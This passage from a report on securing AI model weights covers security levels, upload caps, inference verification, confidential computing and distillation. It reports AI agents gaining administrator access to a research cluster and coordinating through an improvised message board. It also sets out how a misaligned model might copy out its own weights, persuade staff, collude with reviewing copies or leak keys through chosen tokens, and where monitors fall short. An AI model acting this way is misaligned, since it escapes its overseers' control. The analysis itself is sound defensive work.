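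Companies have a fair reason to withhold details of their defences, since publishing them would help attackers. But RAND didn't design its levels as a certification scheme, so two companies could both claim SL3 and mean different things. It would be more convincing if an outside team attacked the system, with access to its design and an employee's credentials, and then published the overall result without the details. RAND's SL3 already includes such an attack, but not publication of the result.

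### Can a model in daily use be safe from a state?

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It considered existing products and standard practice inadequate to defend an internet-connected system against a capable, determined state. A year later, Thiergart asked whether a developer could run its models at all under SL5.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. According to the paper, developers could build SL5 data centres today with proven technology. These would have strictly separated parts, one-way data links, and critical components that engineers have mathematically proved correct.

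The two positions are compatible because the new design limits connections, fixes the software and admits few people, which gives up much of what makes a commercial model useful. The 2026 report recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and trials. The centres protect only models that have already been trained, so a developer would still have to protect the training cluster and the research copies. The report also recommends moving on to detailed design and prototypes, so its claim rests on a design that has not yet been built and tested against attempted theft.

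A state could therefore probably keep a model well guarded if only a small group used it. It seems much less likely that a developer could give the same protection to a model that serves millions of people and that researchers modify every week.

These protections might hinder research a great deal, although the evidence is mostly expert opinion, and RAND's interviewees disagreed about it. At SL4, the security team can veto product and network decisions, and popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so many other packages. At SL5, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a system that customers rely on. The SL5 draft also requires developers to use encrypted drives for large transfers between enclaves. That might rule out training one model across several sites, unless it were enough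 to carry drives between them, for example once a day.

Thiergart, who supports SL5, agrees that the drawbacks of conventional government methods would be too great. She thinks that splitting up information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would make research prohibitively slow, that government clearances take too long, and that the best engineers won't move to a data centre in the desert. Many of them also aren't US citizens and would be hard to replace.

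Security slows development, so each competing developer has a reason to let the others slow down first. But a company that saves time by neglecting security may lose its lead anyway if a rival steals the model. As a compromise, the SL5 Task Force proposes paying for buildings and chips early and postponing the restrictions on daily work until a model is valuable enough to justify them. This is sensible, but somebody has to recognise when a model has become that valuable. Restrictions can't recover weights that have already been stolen, and if the developer waits until a model is obviously dangerous, a state may already have a copy of it or of a slightly weaker predecessor.

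### When the thief is the model

OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster in July 2026, so a developer can't assume every intruder will be human. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model (one whose aims conflict with its developer's) as a new kind of insider. They believe defences against states would also do much to stop such a model, but their draft contains no measures specifically for it.

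Of the defenses against human thieves, the physical and technical barriers apply best to models. An enclave that runs only signed code will reject an unsigned program whether a spy or a model wrote it. The 24-hour wait may be even more useful against a model, which could otherwise write and submit changes faster than people can read them. At SL4, RAND also recommends putting test software inside the protected storage to see whether it can replicate itself and contact the internet. If the software can, an agent might too. Thiergart and colleagues consider a model that signals to the outside by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions, which is one reason to shield the racks.

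Security measures that depend on human nature work poorly against AI models. A model has no criminal record to check, and the threat of prosecution is unlikely to deter it. Limiting how many people have access also does little if one of them gives an agent their credentials.

Two-person approval is also less reliable. It works because an attacker would have to corrupt two people separately. If one copy of a model writes a change and another reviews it, both may have the same flaw or aim, and their two approvals may be worth little more than one. The agents in OpenAI's July incident showed they could coordinate through an improvised message board. At least one approver should be a person who understands the change, though this will take a lot of reviewers' time when models write code faster than people can review it.

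A model could also persuade an authorised employee to make the copy for it. Requiring several people to approve each copy offers some protection, since the model would have to convince all of them.

Thiergart doesn't believe any of these measures could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely. She still argues for strong containment because it could stop a model from immediately copying itself out or taking over the data centre, and give people time to find a better solution.

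## Limiting what can leave an inference server

If an intruder, or the model itself through its tools, takes control of a server that holds the weights, the developer can still slow the theft by limiting how much data leaves the server. This works because the weights are very large and the answers the server has to send are small. The developer can also check that those answers are what the model should have written, or keep the weights encrypted so that control of the server doesn't reveal them. Tests on small models suggest that such measures could stretch the theft of a large model from weeks to years. A password or an encryption key is small enough that it could still get out.

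### The arithmetic of a slow leak

A model with one trillion parameters (weights), at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Sending it takes 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second, or about 3.2 years at 10 kilobytes per second.

Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed using this difference as a defence by capping the total data that a developer's inference servers can upload. The cap would be low enough that even an intruder in full control of the servers couldn't get the weights out. A cap is much simpler to enforce than a rule that depends on recognising an attack. It has to cover all the servers together, because otherwise 10,000 servers could each send a ten-thousandth of the weights.

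But the cap can't be lower than what customers need. Suppose a service writes 10 billion tokens a day. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, count at most about 17 bits of information per token, because 17 yes-or-no choices are enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. The day's output can therefore carry up to:

$$\frac{10^{10}\times 17}{8}\ \text{bytes}\approx 21\ \text{GB}$$

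An intruder who could use all of that capacity could send 1 TB in about 47 days without exceeding the cap. That is an average of about 250 kilobytes per second, so a cap of 10 kilobytes per second would allow only 4% of the service's traffic.

The 47 days are a worst case for the developer. Customers would notice if their answers turned into nonsense, and a thief outside the company receives only the answers sent to accounts the thief controls. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* includes these limits in a simple model of the attack:

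$$T=\frac{M\times c}{E\times N\times s},\qquad P(\text{success})=(1-p)^{T}$$

Here *T* is the number of days, *M* is the size of the weights, and *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression. *E* is the daily output per account, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. The developer's chance of noticing the theft on any given day is *p*. If the thief's accounts receive 1% of the answers, the theft takes almost 13 years instead of 47 days. If they somehow receive all of the answers and *p* is 1%, the theft succeeds 62% of the time.

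### Compression helps both sides

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, but a thief can compress a stolen model further because it doesn't have to work until someone has repaired it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data. It lost only 1.6% in accuracy on a broad knowledge test. A model with random weights that received the same training scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

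At 1.15 bits per weight, the trillion-parameter model shrinks from 1 TB to about 144 GB, and all the transfer times above fall by a factor of seven. The paper suggests that larger models may compress even better, perhaps to 0.1 bits per weight for a model with 70 billion weights. That estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on a test of the repaired model.

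The developer can compress too. If a computer beyond the narrow link can expand the answers again, the link can be narrower. Rinberg and colleagues asked a model to rewrite its answers briefly, then used a language model's predictions to encode the result, which brought answers down to about 3% of their size. Ten billion tokens a day might then need roughly 1 GB. These are the times for the trillion-parameter model:

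| Outgoing data | Weights at one byte each (1 TB) | Weights at 1.15 bits each (144 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 1.7 days |
| 21 GB a day, all permitted output | 47 days | 7 days |
| 1 GB a day, answers rewritten and compressed | 2.7 years | 4.7 months |
| 10 kB per second | 3.2 years | 5.5 months |

Rinberg and colleagues also tried a far smaller channel, in which a weak model asks a strong one ten yes-or-no questions and receives only ten bits in reply. On easier benchmarks, the weak model then solved 23–72% of the problems it had failed but the strong model could solve. Much of the gain, however, came from asking the questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, the weak model solved 23% of these problems with the strong model's answers and 19% when it answered the questions itself. The method is unlikely to replace ordinary answers soon.

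Limits on outgoing data protect the weights less well when a model produces sound or video. A service that streams video, for example, sends far more data per customer than a chatbot, so its cap has to be higher, and an attacker could copy the weights out faster.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* examines three defences applied to the weights: making them harder to compress, making them harder to find, and adding a *forensic watermark*, a hidden mark that identifies a stolen copy. The researchers prefer the watermark because it takes few resources to add and is fairly robust. However, it helps only after the theft, and only if the developer can examine the copy.

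### Checking that answers are genuine

To steal weights through the permitted output, an intruder has to change what the server sends. *Inference verification* checks for such changes by recomputing some of the answers. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the server picks one using numbers that look random but are calculated from a starting value, the *seed*. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed can therefore repeat the choice.

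Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose the following system:

1. The computer that passes answers to customers records every prompt, answer and seed in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. A separate verification server picks records at random, in a way the intruder can't predict.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model once over each prompt and its answer together. This gives the probabilities at every position at once, so it is several times faster than writing the answer again.
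4. It repeats each draw and compares the result with the token that the customer received.
5. It gives each token a score for how plausibly an honest server could have produced it. Staff investigate suspicious patterns, and the developer can slow down an account or isolate a server.

The checks don't need to cover all the traffic. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, 460 random picks have a 99% chance of including at least one, however large the total. Recognising the hidden data is harder, because even a server that isn't leaking data doesn't always reproduce its answers exactly. A busy server may add numbers in a different order from an idle one, which changes the rounding and occasionally changes which of two closely scored tokens is chosen. When Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, about 5% of the points in the resulting texts had more than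 one continuation. On their own machine, with a different model, the figure was 0.2%.

The intruder's freedom is therefore limited to the tokens that the verifier would accept:

$$\text{hidden bits}\le\sum_t \log_2|A_t|$$

*A* is the set of acceptable tokens at position *t*. If it contains only one token, the logarithm of its size is zero and the position can't carry any data. This limit applies however the intruder encodes the data, so the developer doesn't need to guess the method.

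Rinberg and colleagues estimated the limit using 500 prompts from real chats and four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder who wanted to stay undetected could use less than 0.5% of the output's capacity, which would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200. The 47 days in the example above would become about 26 years, or nearly four years if the weights were compressed to 1.15 bits each.

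The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract but as 0.01% in its list of contributions. Even at the lower rate, a verifier that checked all 10 billion tokens would raise a million false alarms a day. A security team can't investigate each one, so it has to combine the evidence, and Rinberg and colleagues leave the method to each developer.

### Adding up weak evidence

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a rule that sets off an alarm when a single token falls in the most dangerous class. The rule raised false alarms on 98% to 100% of harmless streams of 250 answers, and it missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed. This is a harsh test, because the score's inventors meant it as one input among several, but it shows that the scores alone are not a usable alarm.

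Their alternative keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1 and changes with every answer. In simplified form:

$$M_J=\prod_{j=1}^{J}\bigl[1+\lambda\,(A_j-q)\bigr]$$

Here *A* is 1 if answer *j* contains a mismatch of a kind that rounding rarely causes, and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain such a mismatch, and λ sets how much each answer changes the total. Suppose *q* is 10% and λ is 5. An answer with such a mismatch multiplies the total by 5.5, and one without it halves the total. On harmless traffic, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the total does not tend to grow. Four answers in a row with such a mismatch would take it from 1 to 915.

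The alarm sounds when the total reaches 200. By a theorem from the 1930s, harmless traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that level, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 1 in 200 for errors in estimating *q* brings the overall chance of any false alarm to at most 1%. The actual monitor averages seven such totals, each designed to detect a different size of mismatch.

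| Model | Attacker without the seed: median answers before the alarm | Attacker with the seed: highest leak tested, in bits per token | Share of those attacks detected within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught every attacker who lacked the seed and raised no false alarms on harmless streams. Each figure comes from 1,000 streams, but the researchers assembled these by resampling a much smaller set of answers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate streams. The guarantee also assumes the prompts and the server software stay as they were during calibration. On a public service both change constantly, so the developer would have to keep recalibrating.

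The limit on an attacker who knows the seed depends on the model. Rounding causes more large mismatches in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which makes hidden data harder to detect. At 0.03 bits per token, 10 billion tokens a day would carry only 38 MB of hidden data, so 1 TB would take about 72 years. But a 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. The key could be enough for a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights from a less secure location.

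The approach also relies on a verification server and a log that the intruder hasn't reached, and it doesn't cover signals outside the text, such as the timing of answers. It doesn't help if a correctly running model writes out its own weights, because the verifier would compute the same tokens and accept them. The model would first need a way to read its weights, which is another reason to keep them away from its tools.

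### Encrypting the weights while they run

So far the intruder has been able to read the weights, because a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. *Confidential computing* uses features of the hardware to close the chip's memory to everyone else on the machine, including its administrators. In outline:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate key server.
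2. The *accelerator*, the chip that runs the model (usually a GPU), starts up. It accepts only built-in software with the manufacturer's signature, and it records a digital fingerprint of what it loads.
3. The chip signs these fingerprints with an identity key from its manufacture and sends them to the key server. This step is called *attestation*.
4. The key server compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. If they match, it releases the key in a form that only this chip can open.
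5. The chip shuts the rest of the server out of its memory, and only then decrypts the weights and runs the model.
6. It encrypts its results before it lets the server read that memory again. It also encrypts what it sends to other accelerators.

An administrator who copies the server's memory or taps the cables between chips gets only encrypted data. If an intruder installs altered software on the accelerator, the fingerprints change and the key server does not release the key.

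Attestation proves which program is running but doesn't prove that the program is safe. A flaw in approved software could still expose the weights, and the key server becomes an obvious target. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an intruder might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to extract data. Their SL5 draft suggests having the chip enforce an approved order of operations, or allowing only larger operations checked in advance. They don't yet know whether either is practical for training and research.

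Current chips have other gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory, so a weakness in that area could undermine the accelerator too. Vendors also don't claim that their commercial designs resist physical attacks, which matters if a state might send someone into the data centre. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected areas of ordinary processors by measuring timing or power use. Confidential computing makes theft considerably harder, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it alone.

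### Narrow links in practice

The weight enclaves in the SL5 draft combine this protected hardware with a cap on outgoing data. A physical device enforces the cap, so an intruder can't raise it by changing software or stealing a password. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to hold even if nobody notices a theft, with monitoring as an extra layer.

The draft leaves the rate undecided. For example, 10 kilobytes per second would let out about 400 million tokens a day, far too few for the public service above but perhaps enough for a company's own researchers. The draft suggests ways to reduce the data sent out. Work that needs a lot of data can take place inside the enclave. The enclave can drop reasoning traces before sending answers out, or send a summary instead of raw results. A powerful model inside could also send out only the plan of an experiment for less capable models outside to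 carry out.

The cap on the rate of outgoing data has to be based on the smallest useful version of the weights. A developer who assumed one byte per parameter, when a thief could use a version with 1.15 bits per parameter, would set the cap about seven times too high. If the outputs the server has to send aren't much smaller than the model, the developer needs other controls, according to the draft.

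Anthropic already uses a version of this idea. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL3 protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the data flowing out of the environments that hold its weights. Without knowing the cap and the size of the weights, outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. The controls were among more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In the accompanying report, Anthropic expected to implement the ASL-3 measures imperfectly at first. The company appears to still be working on the problem, since Keri Warr of Anthropic is a co-author of both verification papers and the one on compressing answers.

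### Answers that customers pay for

None of these barriers stops distillation, because the cap must allow legitimate answers through and verification only confirms that the answers are genuine. A distiller also needs only a small share of the traffic. A million answers of 500 tokens each contain at most about 1 GB, a twentieth of what the server in the example sends in a day.

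## How distillation carries reasoning into another model

Each answer from a teacher model contains hundreds of examples of which token to write next, and a student model can learn from them. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, a small number may be enough. In 2025, training on 1,000 reasoning traces nearly doubled one student's score on a competition mathematics test. A distilled student usually remains weaker than its teacher, but it can at least occasionally solve problems it couldn't solve before. Reinforcement learning (RL) can then make those successes frequent.

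### Learning from probabilities and from text

Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score, *z*, and turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students to match a teacher's probabilities, which come from this formula:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the *temperature*, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The student computes its own probabilities, *q*, in the same way, and training adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

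$$L_{\text{soft}}=-\sum_i p_i\log q_i$$

The loss is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Hinton and colleagues worked with images and speech, where the options were digits or sounds instead of words. They saw that the probabilities a teacher gives to unlikely answers are also informative. A teacher has a tiny chance of mistaking a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. Raising the temperature during training makes such small probabilities large enough to affect the student. If the correct answers are known, a second term in the loss can also reward the student for giving them.

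On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network (the student) also learned to match the probabilities given by the large one (the teacher), it made only 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, but only 14 after they corrected its bias against answering "3". It had presumably learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for some other digits. A student can therefore acquire an ability that none of its training examples directly demonstrates.

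A customer usually receives only text. The student then learns from a simpler loss, the negative log-probability that it gives to the teacher's words:

$$L_{\text{text}}=-\sum_t \log q(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the teacher's token at position *t*, and the student's input includes all the tokens before it. Developers use the same loss to train a model on ordinary documents, so a distiller needs no special software.

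Suppose the prompt is "The bridge is made of" and there are only three possible words. The last two columns show how strongly one training step pushes each of the student's scores up or down, at a temperature of 1:

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push when the student sees the probabilities | Push when the student sees only the word "steel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steel | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
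| stone | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| glass | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.25 |

With the full probabilities, the loss is 0.90 and can fall to 0.80, its value when the student matches the teacher exactly. The student learns at once that "glass" is a worse answer than "stone". With only the word "steel", the loss is 0.69, and both other words go down equally. But if the student sees ten answers, seven "steel", two "stone" and one "glass", the average push is exactly the one in the fourth column. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that text sampled from the teacher gives the same training signal on average as its probabilities, with added noise. If a developer withholds the probabilities, distillation needs more data but is still possible.

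### Why reasoning traces teach so much

The answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a final answer carries at most about 10 bits of information. A reasoning trace for the same problem can run to thousands of tokens, and the student learns from each of them. It also learns to write out its own steps, which lets it work out intermediate results and build on them, whereas a student trained only on final answers has to produce the answer directly.

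The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company first applied RL directly to a base model, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek added more training stages, which produced R1. The company then used about 800,000 samples to train smaller Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. About 600,000 of the samples contained reasoning, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The small models received no RL of their own. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that, by DeepSeek's account, they still outperformed the small models it had tried to train directly with RL.

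In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked how few traces were enough. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google Gemini model write a trace and an answer for each. They discarded badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 examples from 50 subjects, favouring long traces. Training a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours. That would cost less than $30 at the rental prices in Palisade's replication experiments.

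| Model | Examples used in further training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 (competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting point | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| R1's 32-billion-weight student | About 800,000, of which about 600,000 contained reasoning | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Far more than 800,000 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

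The AIME had only 30 problems, and s1 went from 8 correct answers to 15, but it also improved on the two larger tests. Its teacher scored 60% on the AIME. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced s1's signal to stop with the word "Wait", s1 kept working and its AIME score rose from 50% to 56.7%.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on all 59,000 examples helped little more than training on the selected 1,000, while training on 1,000 chosen at random gave much worse results. An automated grader judged that only 53.6% of the selected traces reached the right answer, so the student evidently learned mostly from how the teacher worked through problems.

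*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that so few examples can suffice because the ability to reason is already latent in the pretrained weights. That fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that RL mostly taught their models when to use reasoning moves they already had. It fits less well with their finding that distillation taught new ones. This is a guess, but the amount of data may explain the difference. A thousand traces may mainly bring out moves the model already has, while several hundred thousand may add new ones.

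Distillation with only a thousand examples relies on a good starting model. Alibaba had already paid to train Qwen, and a model with random weights would learn almost nothing from 1,000 traces.

### Distillation, reinforcement learning, or both

To compare distillation with RL, Javaheri and colleagues trained eight base models on the same mathematics questions by each method. For the five models with at most 3 billion weights, they also tried distillation followed by RL. The teacher was usually a 14-billion-weight Qwen model that had itself been through RL. These are average scores on three sets of mathematics problems:

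| Student | Before training | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | not tested |
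| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | not tested |

RL outperformed distillation on seven of the eight models. Using both in sequence gave the best average on every model where it was tested, beating RL alone by about a point or less for the three Qwen models but by more than six points for Gemma and Llama.

The sequence works well because each method improves something different. *Pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, is the general form of the pass@10 scores in *RepliBench*. For a test of *N* questions, where the model solves question *i* with probability *p* on each attempt, the average is:

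$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^k\bigr]$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At a high *k*, the measure counts roughly how many questions the model can solve at all.

Suppose a test has ten questions. An RL student solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 is 54% and its pass@128 is 60%. A distilled student solves nine, but each only 40% of the time, so its pass@1 is 36% and its pass@128 is 90%. The distilled student scores lower on an ordinary test. But RL can only reinforce solutions that a model sometimes finds, and this student sometimes solves nine questions rather than six. If RL raised its success rate on those nine to 90%, its pass@1 would be 81%.

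In the experiments, distillation raised pass@k more than RL did at high *k*, while RL did more for accuracy. Javaheri and colleagues offer an explanation based on the quantity that each method reduces:

$$\text{distillation: }\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\qquad\qquad \text{RL: }\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p^{*}(y)}$$

Here *y* is a complete answer, *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* is the student's. *p\** is the probability from an imaginary perfect teacher, which gives all correct answers the same probability, much higher than that of any wrong answer. The RL expression applies when the reward includes a bonus for variety. The first sum becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes. Distillation therefore makes the student cover everything the teacher does, even if this puts some probability on wrong answers. The second sum becomes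 large if the student often gives wrong answers, but it can be fairly small when the student leaves out some correct ones. RL can therefore lead the student to use a few reliable solutions and leave out rarer ones.

These results don't settle which method is better on its own. DeepSeek reported the opposite for its small models, and other researchers also disagree. DeepSeek's students may have done so well because their teacher, R1, was much stronger than the one in these experiments. The evidence for combining the methods is limited to small models and mathematics. Still, a company trying to build the best possible model has little reason to stop after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences that seemed to work immediately after distillation failed once the student went through RL.

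### What the student doesn't get

The 32-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 closed 86% of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1 on the AIME, but only 58% on the PhD-level science questions. The science questions require more factual knowledge, and a reasoning trace supplies only the few facts it contains. A smaller student also has less room to store facts.

The distiller's choice of questions also limits what the student learns. DeepSeek devoted about a quarter of its samples to writing, role-playing and other tasks without extended reasoning, because it wanted a model good at more than mathematics and code. A distiller has to write prompts that draw out each ability, whereas a thief who copies the weights gets every ability, including those the thief never thought to test.

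Students also copy habits that don't help them. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) trained a student on 16 solutions per question from QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model from Alibaba, and then applied RL. The student's answers were wordy and repetitive, and its pass@64 was lower than that of a student trained on more varied solutions generated without the stronger teacher. A strong teacher doesn't always provide the best training data, especially if its solutions are all similar.

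Style is hard to separate from ability, though. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the one model that gained more from distillation than from RL, had a habit of writing Python code and then making up the output. RL reinforced this habit because it sometimes produced correct answers. The teacher's traces contained no code, so imitating their style removed the habit and made the student better at mathematics.

### Learning from scores and grades

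Some interfaces return probabilities along with the text, at least for the most likely tokens. These probabilities make *on-policy distillation* possible. The student writes a passage and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every position, so the student gets corrections where it goes wrong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used this method to pass a preference for an animal from teacher to student. A few hundred different passages, used repeatedly, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Tang and colleagues note that developers increasingly use on-policy distillation in the later stages of training.

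Scores can even reveal part of a model's weights. The model's last layer multiplies a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers by a large matrix to produce a score for each of roughly 100,000 tokens. The matrix limits which lists of scores are possible, so someone with enough of them can work out its dimensions and, up to some ambiguity, its contents. Carlini and colleagues did this in 2024 with two older OpenAI models for under $20. They recovered only that one layer, and a customer would still need distillation to reproduce what the rest of the model does.

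A teacher can also help without writing anything for the student to copy. The student writes several answers, the teacher grades them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the student towards the highest-graded ones. A grade carries far less information than a reasoning trace, but it applies to the student's own mistakes. In another method the Frontier Model Forum describes, a third model learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Training rewards the student when the third model can't tell them apart, so the student gradually comes to write like the teacher. Neither method needs access to the teacher's reasoning trace.

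### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on traits that no reader would find in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In their best-known experiment, they made a teacher model prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and filtered out anything that might refer to owls. A student model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. The same effect appeared in later experiments when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces. A student can also pick up related traits, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a related trait sometimes transfers more strongly than the original.

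The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights. Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a mathematical reason, which a simplified version can show. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change, Δ, which produced the fondness for owls. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by δ:

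$$\delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The number η sets the size of the step. The second expression measures whether the student's step points the same way as the teacher's change, and because it is a square, it can't be negative. So when the student imitates the teacher on any prompt, even a request for numbers, its weights tend to move towards the teacher's, and it can pick up the teacher's preference for owls. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different *J*, so the product would no longer be a square and the step could point either way.

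Experiments on real models broadly support this account. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) argues that the link between owls and particular numbers is a meaningless accident of one model's weights, which only a model with the same accidents can decode. When the researchers added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened a meaningful link. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like adding a particular vector to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer.

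Transfer does not strictly require a shared origin. Tang and colleagues tested pairs of small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or design, and found some transfer in every kind of pair. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs produced a student more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student. In these runs, the preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% of runs and 0.8 points. But with on-policy distillation, which gives the student the teacher's probabilities, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Part of that effect came from the probabilities of the animal names themselves, which are a more obvious signal.

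Subliminal learning is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did see it when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. In one of Nief's experiments, a student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% when it had the same general instructions as in training, but in only 13% when those instructions were missing.

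A rival who buys a model's text to train a differently built model would therefore probably gain little from hidden transfer. There is also only modest evidence so far that capabilities can transfer this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites student models that learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, which is much simpler than learning to reason. The visible steps in a trace are far more useful to someone copying a model's reasoning.

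The danger is greater for a developer who distils one of its own models into another built on the same base. A flaw in the teacher, or a *backdoor* (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), could reach the student through data that looks harmless on inspection. This also matters for Lee and colleagues' proposal to use distillation to leave a suppressed ability out of a new model. Their students started from random weights, and a developer who started from the teacher's original base model to save money would take a greater risk.

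## Altering or withholding outputs to prevent distillation

A developer can make its model's answers harder to learn from by hiding the reasoning, rewording the text or choosing words that interfere with the training of a student model, meaning one trained on those answers. In published tests, most of these defences either barely affected the student or made the answers noticeably worse for customers. At least one defence seemed to work but lost its effect once the student went through reinforcement learning (RL). Refusing to answer looks more promising, but it is practical only on a few narrow subjects.

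### Hiding or summarising the reasoning

The simplest defence is to hide the reasoning trace and send only the answer. The customer then can't check how the model reached that answer, which matters much more for a tax calculation than for a recipe.

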